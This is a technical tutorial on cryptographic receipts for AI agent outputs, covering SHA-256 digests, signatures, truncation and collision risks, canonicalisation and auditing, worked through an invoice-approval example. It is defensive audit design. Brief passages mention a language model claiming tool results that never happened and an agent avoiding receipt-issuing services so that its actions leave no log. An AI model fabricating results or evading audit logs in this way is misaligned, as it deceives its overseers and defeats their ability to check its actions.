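# Verifying that a signed output is unchanged: hashing, canonicalisation and later re-verification

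## What is hashed, what is signed and what is compared later

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material, calls software tools and returns results that people or other programs act on. When an agent produces an output, the system around it can compute a short fingerprint of that output and sign a record containing the fingerprint. Anyone who later holds a copy of the output can then test whether it is byte for byte identical to the output that was fingerprinted. This test matters because, by the time an auditor asks about an approval, the text may have gone through a database, an export and a backup, and anyone with access to those could have edited it.

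A *hash function* takes a string of bytes of any length and returns a fixed-length value, the *digest*. A *digital signature* ties a string of bytes to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Builders of agent systems call the signed record a *receipt*. The *signer* holds the private key and issues the receipt. It is often the runtime that executes the agent's tool calls, or a separate service, rather than the model. A *verifier* is anyone who checks a receipt and checks a copy of the output against it.

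### One invoice, from output to later check

Suppose that an agent reads a supplier's invoice and returns this line:

```
{"vendor": "Café Nord", "total": 4.50, "approve": true}
```

The line has 55 characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text as bytes, it takes 56 bytes, because é needs two (C3 A9) and every other character needs one. The runtime reads those 56 bytes and computes their digest with SHA-256, the hash function in nearly all agent receipts. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, which is 32 bytes, or 64 characters in hexadecimal. Call this one D1. (Many receipt formats first rewrite the data by fixed rules, usually the JSON Canonicalization Scheme or JCS, so that equal data gives equal bytes; hashing the 56 bytes as they stand is the simpler case.)

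Next the runtime builds a receipt around D1. Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson for programmers, works through a flight-booking agent whose receipt, cut down and refitted to the invoice, would look like this:

```
{
  "type": "agent.tool_call.v1",
  "agent_id": "invoice-reader",
  "result_hash": "sha256:<D1>",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z",
  "signature": "<signature over the fields above>"
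}
```

The signer turns the fields above the signature into an exact byte string, the *signing input*, and signs that string. The signing input includes D1 but not the 56 bytes. Because the signature covers the output only through its digest, its ability to reveal a changed output depends on how hard it is to find other bytes with the same digest.

The output goes into the company's invoice database and the receipt into an archive. Six months later, a verifier fetches both and makes two checks. The signature must be valid under a *trust anchor*, a public key that the verifier has reason to trust and obtained from a source other than the receipt. The verifier also recomputes the digest of the stored output, which must equal D1. If both checks pass, the result is a *match*.

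If somebody has changed 4.50 to 9.50 in the database in the meantime, only the thirty-fifth byte changes, from 34 to 39. The altered line has a different digest, D2, so the check fails. Repeating the check on a stored copy, or *re-verification*, requires neither the model nor the invoice, which is also why the original 4.50 passes although the amount on the invoice is 45.00.

A programmer can easily check the signature and forget to compare the hash with the output. The verification function in Microsoft's lesson takes only the receipt and returns true if the signature is valid. It doesn't receive the agent's actual result, a list containing one flight. The lesson mentions only in a quiz answer that the auditor must also compare the hash with a separately stored copy of the content. A programmer who copies the function without reading that answer will verify receipts but won't detect changes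 to the outputs.

### How hard it is to make two outputs share a digest

There are far more possible outputs than 256-bit values, so some different outputs must have the same digest. The check is useful because nobody knows how to find them. *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the three properties that make this precise. In what follows, H is the hash function and n is the length of its digests in bits.

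- **Preimage resistance.** Given a randomly chosen digest d, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = d. Trying inputs one after another takes about 2^n attempts.
- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given an input x, nobody can feasibly find a different x′ with H(x′) = H(x). This too takes about 2^n attempts.
- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′). This takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts.

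The exponents come from counting. A good hash function behaves like a random draw from 2^n values, so each attempt hits one particular digest with probability 1/2^n. A collision can fall on any digest, so every pair of inputs is a chance for one. Among k inputs there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair agrees with probability 1/2^n, so a collision becomes likely once k² is near 2^n, or k is near 2^(n/2). Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* gives seven formal definitions to settle what these three informal ones leave open, but the informal ones are enough for choosing a digest.

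The hash property that protects a receipt depends on who is cheating. Someone who edits the invoice database chose neither the original 56 bytes nor their digest D1, and both are fixed because D1 is already in a signed receipt. To get 9.50 past the check, the editor must find a different line with the same digest. Such a line is called a second preimage, and finding one takes about 2^256 attempts.

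A dishonest signer has more freedom, because he can prepare both outputs before any receipt exists. He looks for a collision, which here means two lines, one approving 4.50 and one approving 4500.00, that share a digest, whatever its value. Finding one takes about 2^128 attempts. He holds the key, so he could simply sign a second receipt for the second line, but the supplier or the auditor may already hold the first, and two contradictory receipts are evidence against him. With a collision, a single receipt matches whichever line he chooses to show.

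Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, describe the same fraud with the signer as victim. A contractor prepares two messages with the same digest, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The customer signs the first, and the contractor presents the second with the customer's valid signature. Their remedy is for the signer to keep the original. Two meaningful messages with the same digest do not arise by accident, so anyone who can produce both has shown that somebody engineered them. Hoffman and Schneier add that this defence relies on a person looking at the messages, and that automated systems that act on a signed message at once are harder to protect. This difficulty applies to a payment system that reads "approve": true.

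In agent systems, a supplier can be in the same position as the contractor. When an agent copies text from the supplier's invoice into its output, the supplier chooses some of the bytes that the runtime will hash. To exploit this, the supplier would have to predict the rest of the output exactly, which is hard with a language model but less hard when the output is three short fields. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, distinguishes the malicious preparer from the misbehaving signer. Mixing fresh random bits into the message before hashing gives the signer some protection from the preparer, but it doesn't protect the verifier from the signer, who picks those bits.

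None of these attacks is practical against full SHA-256. NIST puts its strength at 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages, where a strength of N bits means an attack takes about 2^N operations. For second preimages, NIST subtracts from 256 the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. This reduction is zero for the invoice line and 24 bits for a one-gibibyte file, which leaves 232 bits.

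Dang's rule is that a digest truncated to λ bits has λ/2 bits of collision strength, whatever function produced it. He gives the example of SHA-256 truncated to 96 bits, which has 48 bits of collision strength. The times below assume a machine that computes a billion digests a second, a modest rate for a graphics card.

| Digest kept | Second preimage | Time | Collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
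| 256 bits (64 hex characters) | 2^256 | about 4 × 10^60 years | 2^128 | about 10^22 years |
| 96 bits (24 hex characters) | 2^96 | about 2.5 × 10^12 years | 2^48 | about 3 days |
| 64 bits (16 hex characters) | 2^64 | about 585 years | 2^32 | about 4 seconds |

Digests as short as those in the last row have been used in practice. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, records that protect-mcp, a gateway that signs receipts for agents' tool calls, cut its digests to 16 hexadecimal characters (64 bits) before version 0.10.0. Those were digests of the policy that governed a decision, not of an output, and Farley now tells verifiers to treat them as opaque labels. If outputs were hashed this way, a dishonest signer could cheat in an hour or so. JSON permits spaces between its elements, and the invoice line has twelve places to put them. Using up to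 seven spaces in each gives 8^12 = 2^36 versions with the same meaning. The signer hashes 2^32 versions of the line with 4.50 and 2^32 versions with 4500.00. That makes 2^64 cross pairs, of which on average one has matching 64-bit digests. Canonicalisation removes the spaces, but the signer can vary a free-text note or a reference number instead. The outsider's second preimage is also less remote at this length, since a thousand such machines would find one in about seven months.

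Older hash functions fail against the same dishonest signer for a different reason. Researchers found practical collisions in MD5 in 2004 and, soon after, a way to find SHA-1 collisions faster than by brute force. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures from the end of 2013. In December 2022 NIST decided to withdraw Dang's recommendation, and it has moved the explanatory material to the hash functions page, but the withdrawal does not change the arithmetic of truncation.

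Preimage resistance also plays a part, but a receipt containing only D1 can still reveal the output. The property is defined for a randomly chosen digest, and an approved invoice is not random. Someone who knows the supplier and the layout of the line can hash every total from 0.00 to 9999.99 with both values of "approve". These two million guesses take a fraction of a second, and the one that gives D1 is the output.

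### What the signature adds

An unsigned hash stored beside the output does not protect against a deliberate edit, because anyone who can replace the output can usually replace the hash too. Someone who changes 4.50 to 9.50 in the database can compute the new hash, D2, and write it over D1, and the comparison will succeed. This doesn't require breaking the hash function, since anyone can compute a hash. Farley makes a similar point about deletion, that a signed count of the receipts in a log is no use if whoever deletes the receipts can also delete the count.

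If the receipt is signed, the editor can still compute D2, but he cannot produce a valid signature on a receipt that contains it because he lacks the private key. According to Dang, a digital signature lets the verifier establish who signed a message and whether anyone altered it afterwards. The signature identifies the signer only as the holder of a key, so tying that key to a company or a person takes other evidence.

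Unsigned hashes can still be useful. Hoffman and Schneier mention the common practice of downloading a file over an insecure connection and checking it against a hash that arrived by another route. This works because an attacker on the first route cannot alter the hash sent by the second. Signing removes the need to send every digest by a safe route. Only the public key has to reach the verifier safely, once, and every receipt signed under that key can then be sent or stored anywhere.

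Not everything with a field named "signature" offers this. In Abhinaba Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime makes a receipt for each tool call that includes the SHA-256 digest of the raw output. It authenticates the receipt with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make the tag and to check it. As Dang explains, a correct tag shows only that it came from someone who shares the key. That is enough for Basu's purpose, which is to catch a language model that claims results from tool calls that never happened, because the model has no access to the key. It is not enough for an outside auditor, who needs the key to check the tag and could have used that key to write the receipt himself.

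Dang takes the strength of a signature to be the lesser of the signing algorithm's strength and the hash function's collision resistance, and the same reasoning extends to a digest inside a receipt. Ed25519, the signature algorithm in most agent receipts, provides about 128 bits of security, as does SHA-256 against collisions. If the Ed25519 signature covers only a 64-bit digest of the output, the receipt provides just 32 bits of security against a dishonest signer, who can find two outputs with the same digest in about 2^32 hash computations.

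### Receipts with the output inside, and receipts with only its digest

A receipt can contain the output, its digest, or both. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a design for auditing the claims that agents make from documents. When an agent emits an exact quotation, the reference to evidence stores the quotation and the SHA-256 digest of its UTF-8 bytes. It stores both so that a person can read the quotation and the digest identifies the exact encoded text.

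Most agent receipts contain only digests. Microsoft's reasons are that the content may be private and that a digest is the same size however large the result. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) also leaves inputs and outputs out of its receipts, to keep them small and to limit what even the agent's owner can reconstruct from them. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) recommends a digest wherever a receipt must commit to content, because people keep receipts for years and hand them to outsiders.

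Size is no reason to use a digest for the invoice, since D1 takes 64 hexadecimal characters and the output takes only 56 bytes. For short structured outputs, the main reason is privacy, but a digest gives less privacy than it seems to, as the two million guesses show. Farley's format can weaken it further. Its optional payload_digest object holds the SHA-256 value, the size in bytes and, if the implementer wishes, a preview of the first 256 characters. The preview is convenient for a long document, but it would publish the whole invoice line, which has 55 characters.

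A company that issues digest-only receipts must also keep the output itself. If it loses the 56 bytes, it cannot recover them from D1, and the receipt is then a valid signature on the digest of an output nobody has. Running the model again may produce different wording or spacing, and therefore a different digest. The guessing that defeats privacy might recover an output this short, but not a ten-page report. In *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising and auditing agents on a local machine, a receipt is 977 bytes and the accompanying audit export is 978. Offline verification needs both, plus the action in its canonical form and a 113-byte public key, which is the only item the verifier must trust independently. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) addresses the problem by design, preserving the message bytes alongside the signed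 records in one evidence bundle. A builder who chooses digest-only receipts should decide where the output will be stored, and for how long, before issuing the first receipt.

### Where agent receipts come from

Signing a document's hash is an old practice. In 2005, Hoffman and Schneier listed existing uses of hashes, including e-mail signed with S/MIME or OpenPGP, public-key certificates, and published hashes for downloaded files. Software suppliers later added public append-only logs of signed statements. Figuera cites a much older precedent, Mesopotamian clay contracts sealed by named witnesses.

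He traces the vocabulary of "receipts" for agent actions to projects from 2024 to 2026. An early definition, in Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), lists an identifier, the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, a time and a signature. Two months later, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) required any system that polices agents at runtime to produce tamper-evident receipts that bind the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. By August 2026 there were many such proposals, and Sahu cites seven concurrent drafts for signed or chained records of agent activity, including Farley's.

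These drafts are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most Internet standards. Farley's, at revision 03 in August 2026, and Sahu's, at revision 00, are individual submissions and work in progress. They lapse after six months unless renewed, and implementers should check for later revisions. Microsoft describes Farley's format as "currently in the standards process", which overstates its status, because the draft aims only at informational status and no working group backs it.

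The motive is much the same across these sources. Sahu objects that ordinary logs are "written by, and mutable by, the same operator whose conduct is in question". Farley worries that a compromised or malicious operator of a central logging service can alter or drop entries without a trace. In Microsoft's lesson, an auditor receives the log files for 50,000 bookings and asks how he can know that nobody edited them.

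A signature only partly addresses the auditor's concern, because in most of these systems the operator also controls the signing key. Figuera surveys the field and finds that in many projects the signer is on the operator's side, whether it is the agent platform, a sidecar process, a proxy or a gateway. He is promoting a rival protocol, in which the service that receives the agent's call signs the receipt, but Sahu also concedes that whoever has the key can re-sign an edited history from any point forward. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log run within the operator's domain may show tampering but still requires the auditor to trust the operator.

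An operator-signed receipt is still better than a log file. People who can reach the database but not the key, including most employees and most intruders, cannot forge one. The receipt also commits the operator once someone outside the company has a copy. If the supplier holds the receipt containing D1, the company can sign a new receipt for a different total, but it cannot erase the supplier's copy.

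## Deciding what the digest covers and who computes it

The digest D1 covers the 56 bytes of the agent's answer. It doesn't cover the invoice or the message the runtime later sent to the payment system, even if that message contains the same total. To interpret a match, a verifier needs to know which bytes the signer hashed, what else the signature covers and where in the system the signer read the output.

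### Which bytes to hash

The invoice job leaves several things the runtime could hash. A tool extracts the text of the supplier's PDF, the model reads that text and writes its answer, and the runtime keeps a transcript of the exchange.

Hashing only the final answer, as in the example so far, reveals any later change to the approved amount but preserves no evidence of how the agent arrived at 4.50.

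The runtime in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* hashes the raw tool result before the model sees it. If the extraction tool returns a total of 45.00 and the model writes 4.50, the digest commits to 45.00, and anyone who compares the stored tool result with the answer will find the mistake. But the receipt doesn't cover the answer, so it stays valid if someone later changes 4.50 to 9.50 in the answer.

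A digest of the whole transcript covers both, but to check one total, an auditor then needs every message byte for byte, including instructions and data he may not be entitled to see. If a single message is lost, the digest can't be verified. Hashing each step separately avoids these problems. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that can issue receipts at four stages: pre_input, pre_tool, post_tool and pre_output. In the invoice job, the extracted text would fall under post_tool and the answer under pre_output.

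Attached files need digests of their own. If the answer refers to invoice.pdf, its digest covers the file's name and not the file.

Some receipts for agents don't cover the output. Farley warns that his access decision receipt shows only that a policy allowed a tool call, and that a separate receipt, issued afterwards, should record whether the tool ran and what it returned. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a receipt with a hash of the request, the model's name, the policies applied and an outcome such as ALLOWED or BLOCKED, but no field for a hash of the response. (Like Farley's, this is an individual Internet-Draft and work in progress, at revision 02 in August 2026.) Chueayen's receipt could show that the company let the invoice request through, but it wouldn't help someone who suspects that the total has changed.

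Farley's optional payload_digest can hold the digest of a tool's input, its output or some other large payload, but none of the object's three members records which. A builder who uses it should specify which payload was hashed in another signed field.

### What to sign with the output

Suppose Café Nord sends a second invoice for 4.50, this time for a delivery that never arrived, and the agent answers with "approve": false. An employee discards that answer and files the first answer, with its receipt, under the second invoice. The signature is valid and the recomputed digest equals D1, so the result is a match. The signer did sign this output and nobody has changed it, but it was the answer to the first invoice.

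Short outputs are easier to pass off as answers to a different question. Every "yes" from an agent is the same three bytes, so a signed "yes" to "Is this a duplicate?" can be presented as the answer to "Should we pay it?"

The remedy is to hash the input too, and to put both digests in one receipt:

```
{
  "receipt_id": "r-1042",
  "input_hash": "sha256:<D3>",
  "output_hash": "sha256:<D1>",
  "model": "<provider and model>",
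  "policy_hash": "sha256:<D4>",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z"
}
```

Here D3 is the digest of the request, including the first invoice. A verifier who holds the second invoice computes a different digest, which shows that the receipt was issued for a different request. The same signature must cover both D1 and D3, because if the signer signs them in separate statements, the employee can pair either statement with one from another job.

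The input hash has to cover whatever distinguishes one request from the next. Hashing only the instruction "Read the attached invoice" gives the same digest for every invoice, and hashing a link to the PDF doesn't cover the PDF's contents. Chueayen hashes the request body as the caller sent it, before any redaction, so that anyone who holds the original can reproduce the digest.

Web servers can solve the same problem with the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, the standard for signing web requests and responses. When a server signs a response, it can include parts of the request in the signing input. In one of the standard's examples, the response is a generic error message that could answer any request, and the server signs it together with the request's method, path, query and content digest. The response doesn't repeat those values, so the client must keep the original request to check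 the signature. If an intermediary rewrote the request on its way to the server, the server may sign values that the client never sent, in which case the client's check will fail.

Two identical requests still have the same input hash, so a receipt also needs a unique identifier. Chueayen requires one, while Farley leaves it to implementers to add a nonce, a value meant for a single use. Either helps only if someone checks for reuse. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a runtime that checks agents' actions against passes issued in advance. The runtime marks a pass's nonce as used and stores the receipt in its database before it returns a decision, so two agents cannot both use the same pass.

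The other fields in the example, including the model's name, are claims by the signer, and a valid signature shows only that the signer made them. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual draft, goes further by binding the model's identity and the input and output hashes to evidence from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. According to the later revision 02 in the IETF archive, the receipt contains only measurements and a hash reference to that evidence, and the verifier must still check the evidence itself.

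A digest identifies a policy better than a name does, because a company can edit a policy and keep its name. Farley adds that the digest is evidence only if an outsider can recompute it from published bytes. The time in a receipt also needs to be tied to a clear event. *ZeroGate* uses the time when the gate checked the pass, and warns against reading it as the time of the later write to the cloud service.

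Errico requires much more context, including the session, the human the agent acts for, the service account, the agent instance, their privileges and any human approval. These fields let an auditor ask who approved the invoice and with what authority. They also put personal data into a record that people may keep for years.

### Where to read the output

An answer usually passes through several programs between the model and the payment system, and any of them can change its bytes. One may parse the JSON and write it out again, another may remove personal data, and a gateway may repackage the message.

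Python's standard JSON library, for example, reads the invoice line and by default writes it back like this:

```
{"vendor": "Caf\u00e9 Nord", "total": 4.5, "approve": true}
```

The data is the same, but the line now has 59 bytes and a new digest, D5. If the runtime captured the output before this step and the database stores the version produced by it, the check fails even though nobody tampered with the data. Canonicalisation can remove such differences.

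Canonicalisation can't remove a change of meaning. If a filter misreads the decimal point and turns 4.50 into 450 before capture, the signer hashes the wrong line and every later check of that line succeeds. If the error happens after capture, a verifier who receives the filter's version sees a mismatch.

The worst case for an auditor is when the runtime archives one copy of the captured output and the filter changes the other on its way to the payment system. The archived line will always match D1, even though the company paid 450. To prevent this, the program that acts on the output has to hash what it is about to use. In *ZeroGate*, the client hashes the final message again just before sending it and reconstructs the action, rather than relying on the fingerprint in the pass.

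The capture point also determines whom the verifier has to trust:

| Capture point | Bytes under the digest | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | The answer as the agent reports it | The operator, and an agent that a malicious document may have misled |
| Runtime | The answer as it came from the model | The operator |
| Gateway | The message as it left the operator's system | The operator |
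| Receiving service | The message as it arrived | The service |

Figuera gives examples of each arrangement. In the Agent Passport System, the executing agent signs. Pipelock signs in a separate process beside the agent's runtime, and its documentation ranks signing inside the agent's process as the weakest arrangement. AgentROA signs at the gateway where traffic leaves the operator's network. In Sahu's design, too, the enforcement point beside the agent signs, not the agent. Moving the key out of the agent's process protects it from a misbehaving agent, but not from a dishonest operator.

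### Receipts from the service that receives the action

Figuera's *Notarized Agents* puts the capture point beyond the operator's reach. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
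2. The service checks the token and performs the action, or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, SHA-256 digests of the canonicalised input and output, a status and the time.
4. The service encrypts this to the owner's key, signs the encrypted envelope with its own key and submits it to a public append-only log.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token. For each receipt, he checks the proof that it is in the log, verifies the service's signature and decrypts the contents.

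On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting network time. The signed envelope is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the action.

"Input" and "output" are from the service's point of view. When the agent sends the invoice line to a payment service, the receipt's *input* hash covers that line and its output hash covers the service's reply. If the document store that supplied the invoice also issued receipts, its output hash would cover the text with 45.00. An owner with copies of both messages, even from the operator, could then establish that the agent received 45.00 and sent 4.50. But an answer that the agent only displays to a person doesn't reach a service that issues receipts, so nobody signs a receipt for it.

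The owner no longer has to trust the agent or its operator not to forge receipts, because neither holds a service's signing key. Instead, he has to trust the service, the token's issuer and the registry that links keys to services. This helps if an unrelated company runs the payment service, but not if the agent's operator does. A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services involved is honest and suggests comparing receipts from all of them, but he doesn't claim that this gives a cryptographic guarantee.

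Missing receipts are harder to deal with. An agent that avoids participating services leaves an empty log, which the owner can't distinguish from inactivity. The log's operator can also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten will verify. The most immediate obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. For now, most builders will have to sign on the operator's side and quickly send copies of the receipts to outsiders.

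Both ends of a call can also sign. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), an individual draft at revision 02, lets the caller add a second signature over the same record of the call. If each side hashes its own copy of the output before signing, they will discover any change in between because their digests will differ.

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs the receipt first, and an enforcement service then signs the agent's signature. The IETF standard advises against relying on signatures of signatures because they don't cover the underlying content in the way people expect. The second signer should therefore sign both the content and the first signature. If one company runs both signers, the second signature gives an outsider little extra assurance.

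### Several parts under one digest

An output may consist of an answer and several files. Joining the parts before hashing them loses the boundaries between them, so different outputs can have the same digest. The lists ["ab","c"] and ["a","bc"] both become abc, or 61 62 63 in bytes. A total of 45 with the reference 01 becomes 4501, as does a total of 450 with the reference 1. The strength of SHA-256 doesn't help, because the input bytes are the same in both cases.

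Farley points out that a separator only moves the ambiguity. If the separator is a vertical bar, ["a|b","c"] and ["a","b|c"] both become a|b|c.

His solution, which he specifies for policy files, is a *manifest*, a list of file names with a separate digest for each file. For the invoice job it could look like this:

```
{
  "construction": "invoice-output-v1",
  "files": [
    {"name": "answer.json", "sha256": "<D1>"},
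    {"name": "invoice.pdf", "sha256": "<D6>"}
  ]
}
```

The signer hashes the exact bytes of each file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest sorted by name, canonicalises the manifest and hashes it to get the digest D7, which goes into the receipt. Because the entries are sorted, D7 doesn't depend on the order in which a program reads the directory. Renaming a file changes D7 because the names are part of the manifest. When a check fails, a verifier who has the manifest can tell which file has changed.

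A verifier who has only the PDF can check it too, but he needs the whole manifest, including the digests of files he isn't supposed to see. If the contents of those files are easy to guess, their digests may reveal them.

A *Merkle tree* is a way to commit to many values with one hash and later reveal some of them. Farley's draft offers one as an option for the fields of a receipt, and it would work equally well for the fields of an output. The signer writes each field as a small canonicalised JSON object, called a leaf, with the field's name, its value and a random salt:

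```
{"name":"approve","salt":"<random>","value":true}
```

He sorts the leaves by name and hashes them in pairs. In the formulas below, || joins byte strings, which is safe here because every hash is 32 bytes long.

```
A    = SHA-256(00 || leaf for "approve")
T    = SHA-256(00 || leaf for "total")
V    = SHA-256(00 || leaf for "vendor")
N    = SHA-256(01 || A || T)
root = SHA-256(01 || N || V)
```

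The signed receipt contains only the root. To show an auditor the approval but not the supplier or the amount, the company gives him the "approve" leaf and the hashes T and V. He computes A, N and the root, then compares the result with the signed root. He learns that there are two other fields but not their values.

The first byte, 00 or 01, stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a leaf, and the name in the leaf stops anyone from presenting one field's value as another's.

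Verifiers must also use the same tree shape. The proof for "vendor" is the single hash N, but a program that pads the tree to four leaves would require two hashes and reject a valid proof. Farley fixes the shape for any number of leaves by splitting at the largest power of two below that number.

With three fields, a plain list of salted hashes is simpler. Farley refers implementers who don't need a tree to SD-JWT, an existing standard that uses such a list. The tree saves space when there are many fields. With a thousand fields, a proof has at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, while the full list takes 32,000 bytes.

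Selective disclosure can also mislead. An auditor who sees "approve": true without the total doesn't know what the agent approved. Farley's draft allows evidence to be attached to a decision but forbids showing that a requirement was "satisfied" while hiding the source of that finding. By the same reasoning, a builder should put the approval and the total in one leaf if neither makes sense alone.

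### Fields outside the signature

A field can appear in a signed receipt without being under the signature. The receipt printed in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* has eight fields besides the signature, but the formula for its HMAC lists only five:

| Field | Content in the printed example | In the HMAC |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | email_search | Yes |
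| input_hash | SHA-256 of the canonical parameters | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 of the raw output | Yes |
| result_count | 3 | No |
| facts | Sender and subject of an e-mail | No |
| timestamp_ms | The time in milliseconds | Yes |
| duration_ms | 150 | No |

The paper's HMAC formula omits result_count and facts, so changing either leaves the signature valid, although the paper claims that changing the result count invalidates it. The system checks the model's claims against these two fields. For the invoice, facts would contain the total of 45.00, and anyone who could write to the receipt store could change it to 4.50, making the model's mistake look correct. The model doesn't have that access, because the runtime stores the receipts. The problem could easily be fixed by adding the missing fields to the HMAC, or by extracting them again from the stored raw output after checking it against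 output_hash.

Fields that a builder adds later are a more general problem, and the drafts handle them differently. Sahu specifies a signature over seven named members and tells verifiers to ignore any others and leave them out of the signing input. None of the seven is meant for an output digest, so D1 has to go inside params, the member for details of the action. If a builder instead adds output_hash at the top level, the receipts will verify even after someone replaces D1 with D2. Sahu states that a member needing protection can't be added in this way.

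The next receipt in Sahu's chain gives some protection because it contains a hash of the entire previous line, including unknown members, so replacing D1 would break the link. But the newest receipt has no successor, and a verifier who receives one receipt on its own can't check the link.

By contrast, Chueayen requires verifiers to reject any receipt with an unknown top-level field. If the same builder adds output_hash to one of these receipts, verification fails and he discovers the problem before relying on the field. However, every new field needs a new version of the format, which old verifiers can't read. Under Sahu's rule, a signer can add a second signature with a newer algorithm, and old verifiers will still check the first.

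Farley's rule for his main receipt format combines these advantages by having the signature cover the whole payload. Verifiers can ignore the meaning of an unfamiliar member, and its bytes are still protected. Only the signature object, which includes the names of the algorithm and the key, is left unsigned. Changing either name makes verification fail, but Farley still tells verifiers not to treat the names as signed statements. This is the best of the three approaches for a builder who expects to add fields.

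HTTP signatures don't cover the whole message, but they do cover the list of signed parts. A verifier can therefore check that the list includes every part it requires. It should do this because a valid signature that doesn't cover the Content-Digest field doesn't protect the body.

### Outputs that a reader can guess

Recovering the invoice line from D1 takes up to two million guesses, but if an agent's output is either "approve" or "deny", two are enough. A reader with a thousand such digests can tell how often the answer was the same without guessing at all, because equal outputs have equal digests.

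The usual defence is a *salt*, a random value that the signer hashes together with the output. Farley requires at least 16 random bytes, recommends 32 and wants a new salt for every field. With 16 bytes, someone guessing "approve" would have to try it with up to 2^128 salts. The company keeps the salt with the output, outside the receipt, and gives both to a verifier, who can then recompute the digest. If the company loses the salt, it can't prove what the output was.

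Salts can bring back the joining problem. Farley allows signers to publish a separate commitment to a field, which they compute by hashing the salt followed by the value. If a 32-byte salt ends in the character 1 and the value is 4.5, the same bytes also read as a 31-byte salt followed by 14.5. If the verifier accepts any salt of at least 16 bytes, a dishonest signer can choose such a salt and later claim either amount. Fixing the salt's length prevents this. So does putting the salt and the value in separate JSON members, as in the leaves of the Merkle tree.

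A salt doesn't hide a value that readers can work out from another field. The size field in Farley's payload_digest is 7 for "approve" and 4 for "deny". The invoice line is 56 bytes long with "approve": true and 57 with "approve": false.

The signer can instead use a keyed hash such as HMAC, so that nobody without the key can test a guess. Chueayen recommends this for issuers that need pseudonymity, and acknowledges that third parties can then no longer reproduce the hash offline. An auditor who is given the key to check one output can also test guesses against every other digest made with that key. Unless the signer adds a salt, equal outputs still produce equal digests.

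Figuera avoids guessing by outsiders in another way, by encrypting the whole receipt, digests included, so that only the agent's owner can read it.

For outputs that outsiders must check, separate salts are better than a shared key because revealing one salt exposes only one output. Signers needn't store every salt, since Farley also permits them to derive salts from a master secret. A company could compute each salt from that secret and the receipt's identifier, then disclose the salt for a single invoice without revealing the secret.

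## Canonicalising structured output so that equal data gives equal bytes

D1 is the digest of the exact 56 bytes that the runtime received, so it no longer matches once a program has parsed the invoice line and written it out again, as Python did in producing the 59-byte line with digest D5. Other programs change the spacing, the key order or the number format in their own ways. PostgreSQL's jsonb column type doesn't keep the order of the keys, and may return this:

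```
{"total": 4.50, "vendor": "Café Nord", "approve": true}
```

This is the same data and still 56 bytes, but it has a different digest. This also happens with datasets that agents publish for each other. In an example from *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026), re-encoding the value 34 as 34.0 changes the dataset's checksum, just as changing 34 to 43 would.

The usual remedy is *canonicalisation*. The signer rewrites the data by fixed rules and hashes the result, and the verifier does the same to the stored copy and compares the digests. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) sets out the rules that most agent receipt formats cite. Farley's format uses them, as do *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of language-model APIs, and *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft and work in progress.

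JCS is specified in RFC 8785, an independent contribution to the RFC series published for information only. The IETF also publishes its standards in that series, but RFC 8785 is not a candidate for any level of Internet Standard. A receipt format has to follow JCS only if its own specification adopts it.

### JCS applied to the invoice

1. **Check the input.** JCS accepts only data that fits I-JSON, a restricted form of JSON. No object may contain the same name twice. Every string must be valid Unicode. Every number must be expressible as an IEEE 754 *double*, the 64-bit floating-point format that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers. The invoice line passes.
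2. **Remove whitespace between tokens.** The line loses five spaces and shrinks to 51 bytes. The space inside "Café Nord" stays, because it is part of the data.
3. **Write strings with as few escapes as possible.** Only the quotation mark, the backslash and the control characters U+0000 to U+001F need one. Five control characters have short forms (\b, \t, \n, \f and \r), and the rest become \u and four lowercase hexadecimal digits. All other characters appear as themselves, so é stays é even if the input spelled it \u00e9.
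4. **Write numbers as JavaScript does.** 4.50 becomes 4.5, which leaves 50 bytes.
5. **Sort the names in every object.** This includes objects inside other objects and inside arrays. The elements of an array keep their order, because in JSON that order is part of the data.
6. **Encode the result in UTF-8.**

The result is a single line:

```
{"approve":true,"total":4.5,"vendor":"Café Nord"}
```

It has 49 characters and 50 bytes:

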